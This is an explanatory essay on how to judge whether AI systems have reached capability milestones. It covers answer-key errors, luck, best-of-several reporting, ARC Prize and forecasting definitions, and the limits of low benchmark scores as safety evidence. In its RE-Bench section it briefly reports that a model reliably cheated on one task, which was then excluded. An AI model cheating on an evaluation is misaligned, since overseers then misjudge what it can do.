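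Self-driving cars are hardest to compare with human drivers on the rarest crashes. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's September 2026 claim that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. Fatal crashes in the United States happen roughly once per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to establish with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

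## How to judge whether a milestone has been reached

Forecasters, prize organisers and safety teams have to decide from a score whether a milestone has been reached. They usually set a threshold, such as 90%. Near the top of the scale, a few faulty questions or a small difference in the rules can change whether a system reaches the threshold.

### What a 90% mark demands

Suppose 7% of the answers in a test's key are faulty and systems never match them. A perfect system then scores 93%, so no system can reach a 95% milestone. A system can reach a 90% milestone, but only by getting 90/93, or about 97%, of the remaining questions right.

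| Milestone | Accuracy needed on sound questions | Errors allowed per 100 sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 14.0 |
| 85% | 91.4% | 8.6 |
| 90% | 96.8% | 3.2 |
| 92% | 98.9% | 1.1 |
| 95% | impossible | – |

With 7% of the answer keys wrong, a 90% threshold meant to allow ten errors in a hundred allows only about three. The threshold should have been 83.7%. A perfect system could score 95% only by matching 29% of the faulty keys.

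Luck also affects whether a system's score reaches a milestone. On a 200-question test, a system that would get 88% of all similar questions right has a 23% chance of scoring 90% or more. One that would get 92% right has a 12% chance of scoring below 90%.

Reporting the best of several runs makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a system averages 88.5% on a test, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. A single run has a 7% chance of reaching a 90% milestone, but the best of ten runs has a 50% chance. The chance is the same if ten equally good systems each take the test once, so a milestone that only requires one system to pass tends to be reached a little early.

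### One benchmark, two verdicts

The ARC Prize contest set its target at 85% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This target is well above the average person's score of 60% and below the 100% that people achieve as a group, so it doesn't correspond to the performance of any particular group of people.

The 85% mark also comes with conditions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system must reach it on a private set of puzzles within limits on computing, and its makers must publish their solution to receive a prize. In 2025, ARC Prize also barred internet access, which excluded models that run on their developers' servers, such as GPT and Claude. Those models could appear on a separate leaderboard but could not win the competition.

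The best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize contest scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the winner scored 91.25%. The contest sets tight computing limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that had twelve hours on four graphics processors and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The contest therefore shows when a small, offline, open-source system passed 85%, but the best AI systems may have been able to do so earlier.

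ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

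The 99.9% is also the best of six results, one for each setting of how long the model reasons. The lowest was 96.7% and the average was 98.3%, so reporting the best result instead of the average added 1.6 points, compared with 37 from changing the scaffold.

ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard scaffold. Using that scaffold also lets ARC Prize compare companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the company recommends its own settings because they match how people use the models in its products. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models, and OpenAI's settings are better for measuring what its product can do. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes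 a widely repeated example, in which Astra's 99.9% was compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard scaffold.

The test setup can also change which model leads. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with OpenAI's features but 70.3% with the standard scaffold, on which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for a score of 100%, but the best entry under its rules scored 72.56%, so nobody has won the prize.

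ARC Prize concluded that GPT-6 Astra had passed human parity in one respect, the number of actions it takes. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. People who gave up on a level don't count toward its baseline, so the standard is stricter than one based on everyone who tried. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

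### A forecasting question with four conditions

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, sets four conditions that a single system must meet, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person. One is to score at least 90% on the pronoun test WinoGrande or a similar test. Another is to match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics sections of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. A third is to pass a Turing test reliably by convincing judges in conversation that it is human.

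Errors in the answer key can affect whether a system meets the WinoGrande condition. Each question has two possible answers, so a system gets credit on a wrongly keyed question exactly when its answer is wrong. If 5% of the keys were wrong, a system would need a true accuracy of 94.4% to score 90%.

The SAT condition clearly specifies its human reference group, but the rules require the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. An online commenter noted that current models have probably been trained on more than that and that developers are unlikely to disclose the details. A system could therefore fail to qualify even if it has the required mathematical ability.

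According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), the Turing test is the hardest condition because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can look for whatever exposes the model. For example, they could ask for something the developer's terms of service forbid, and a polite refusal would give the model away. Failing for that reason would reflect how the developer trained the model, not a lack of ability.

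In late October 2025, the forecasters estimated that the milestone would be reached on October 17, 2027. That date depends on how fast AI improves and on whether someone builds a system that fits the rules and arranges the tests.

### What comes after "RE-Bench saturation"

RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks described earlier, has no maximum score, so anyone who forecasts its saturation has to choose what score counts as saturated. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) chose 1.5 for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one that models could pass by luck and another on which a model reliably cheated.

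| RE-Bench score | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | Median person after two hours |
| 0.66 | Median person after eight hours |
| 1 | Expert reference solution |
| 1.22 | 90th percentile of human attempts |
| 1.5 | "Saturation", roughly the best person's average |
| 1.67 | Average of the estimated ceilings for the tasks |

The best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, above the median person and the experts' reference solutions but below the top tenth of human attempts and the saturation mark. Any of these four thresholds could reasonably define "human level" on this test.

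The assumed ceiling also affects the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past records, with a ceiling of about 2.0, although the estimated ceilings averaged 1.67. If the curves are equally steep, going from 0.6 (the best score in early 2025) to 1.5 takes about 40% more progress with the lower ceiling. Their extrapolation put saturation in 2026, and they found that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by around half a year.

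The milestone they were forecasting was a "superhuman coder", not saturation of RE-Bench. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for each human engineer. They listed what a system that had saturated RE-Bench would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives medians, with Lifland's 80% ranges in brackets. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

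| Remaining gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 14.7 |

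The medians add up to about three and a half years for Lifland and just over six for FutureSearch. The forecasts are shorter than these sums because they allow for AI speeding up the research along the way. Uncertainty about the gaps is far larger than the half-year effect of the ceiling. Lifland's range for the first gap alone runs from two months to 12 years.

The estimates also changed after publication. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, and its median date for a superhuman coder moved from December 2028 to March 2030. In December 2025, the forecasters disclosed a programming error that had made the median about nine months too early.

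In an online discussion of this kind of forecast, a critic objected that the gaps are, by definition, the abilities nobody can yet measure well. Developers improve fastest at what they can measure, so recent progress on benchmarks would overstate how quickly they will close the gaps. The forecast's wide ranges partly allow for this, but Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that most of the figures rest on judgement.

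### Different definitions or different forecasters

Some people claim that a milestone has been reached without saying what would count as reaching it. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It adds that some of the impressive results from that month came from a stronger internal OpenAI model, not GPT-6 Astra, the model both men were discussing.

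Two outlooks from 2026 define what they predict, but their predicted dates are about 20 years apart. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

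The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more demanding milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, if the milestone comes this century, the median dates are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

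The definitions explain part of the difference. Most people could not outperform the top tenth of lawyers, let alone the top tenth of every desk profession. The word "every" also means that the date depends on the occupation where AI progresses most slowly.

Legg's own estimates help show how much the definition matters. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories. If minimal AGI arrived at the start of 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. The panel's dates are 13 to 19 years later than that, even though its milestone seems no more demanding than full AGI.

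In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a weakly general AI system in October 2027 and, under a separate question, a general one in June 2033. The forecasts for the two definitions were less than six years apart, and the two groups of forecasters probably overlapped.

So most of the 20-year difference probably comes from who answered and what they knew at the time. The panel answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra came out, while Legg gave his 65% in November. Experts and superforecasters on the panel differed by only three years, so the larger disagreement is between the panel and Legg.

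The recent forecasting record supports people like Legg, at least over short periods. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is too short to show who will be right about the 2040s, when unexpected obstacles could matter more.

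### Low scores as evidence of safety

Developers have also used benchmarks to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. For instance, if a model fails most tasks on a demanding hacking test, its developer can argue that it lacks the skill to cause serious harm by hacking.

Errors in an answer key can deny a good system its prize in a contest, but they are riskier in a safety test, where they make a capable model look harmless. The first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had a score ceiling of about 57%. If it had been a safety test with an alarm at 60%, even a perfect model might never have triggered the alarm.

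Chance also makes low scores less reassuring. Suppose the alarm threshold is 50% and a model solves 45 of 100 tasks. The 95% interval extends to about 55%, so the result doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. If 10% of the tasks are impossible to pass, the interval for the other tasks extends to about 61%.

Reporting the best of many runs inflates a claim of achievement, but it is appropriate for a safety limit because someone who wants to misuse a model can try repeatedly and choose the best scaffold. A safety team that had tested GPT-6 Astra only with ARC Prize's standard scaffold would have missed much of what the model could do.

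Saturation removes this kind of evidence. A score near the ceiling shows that a model has at least the ability the test requires, but it puts no upper limit on that ability, so it can't provide the evidence required for a safety argument about what the model can't do. A saturated benchmark is still useful for showing what models can do. In an interview for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that even a benchmark that is saturated on release makes vague impressions of progress more precise.

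Harder tests would restore the upper limit for a while, but they would be expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. Models may also catch up before a test is finished. Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode for Epoch AI, said in the same interview that models had already mastered many of its early tasks before its release. In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, so the developers can make the test harder by choosing larger programs.

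Anthropic faced this problem in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests the company had used to show that earlier models were below a level requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and all 16 said it could not. With so few answers, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed even if the 16 had been a random sample. Outsiders may also doubt a company's survey of its own staff.

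In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research progress. Again, the decision did not rest on a benchmark score. The threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

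A rule of this kind lets a company act before a test shows that it should, and it doesn't depend on an answer key. But it is harder for others to check. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

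### Reaching a verdict

When a benchmark can still show whether a milestone has been reached, evaluators should set the rules before they see a score. They need to specify the model, its scaffold and settings, the number of runs, and the people whose performance the human-level threshold represents.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model is better than the average tax accountant. Its test has 500 questions, and 40 accountants with the same tools and time limit as the model averaged 84%. The company commits to a single run, in which the model answers 440 questions correctly, or 88%.

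The next step is to audit the failures. Reviewers check all 60 questions the model missed, along with a random 100 of the 440 it got right. The company mixes the two groups and hides the model's answers from the reviewers. The reviewers find 27 faulty questions among the 60 and two among the 100, which suggests about nine among the 440. The test then has about 36 faulty questions, or 7%, and a noise ceiling of about 93%.

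Both scores need correcting. Without the faulty questions, the model got about 431 of 464 right, or 93%. The accountants also lost points to faulty answer keys, and rescoring raises their average to, say, 88%. Correcting only the model's score would have made its lead nine points instead of five.

The last step is to give an interval for each score. The model's interval runs from 90.6% to 95.2%. The estimate of nine faulty questions among its correct answers is rough, but even 30 would lower its score by less than half a point. If the choice of accountants makes their average uncertain by two points either way, that average lies between 86% and 90%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the company can say its model beat the average accountant on this test.

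If the company had set a stricter milestone of 97% on the sound questions, the model would have failed. A 95% milestone would have left the result undecided, because that score lies inside the interval, and the company would have needed more questions to settle it.
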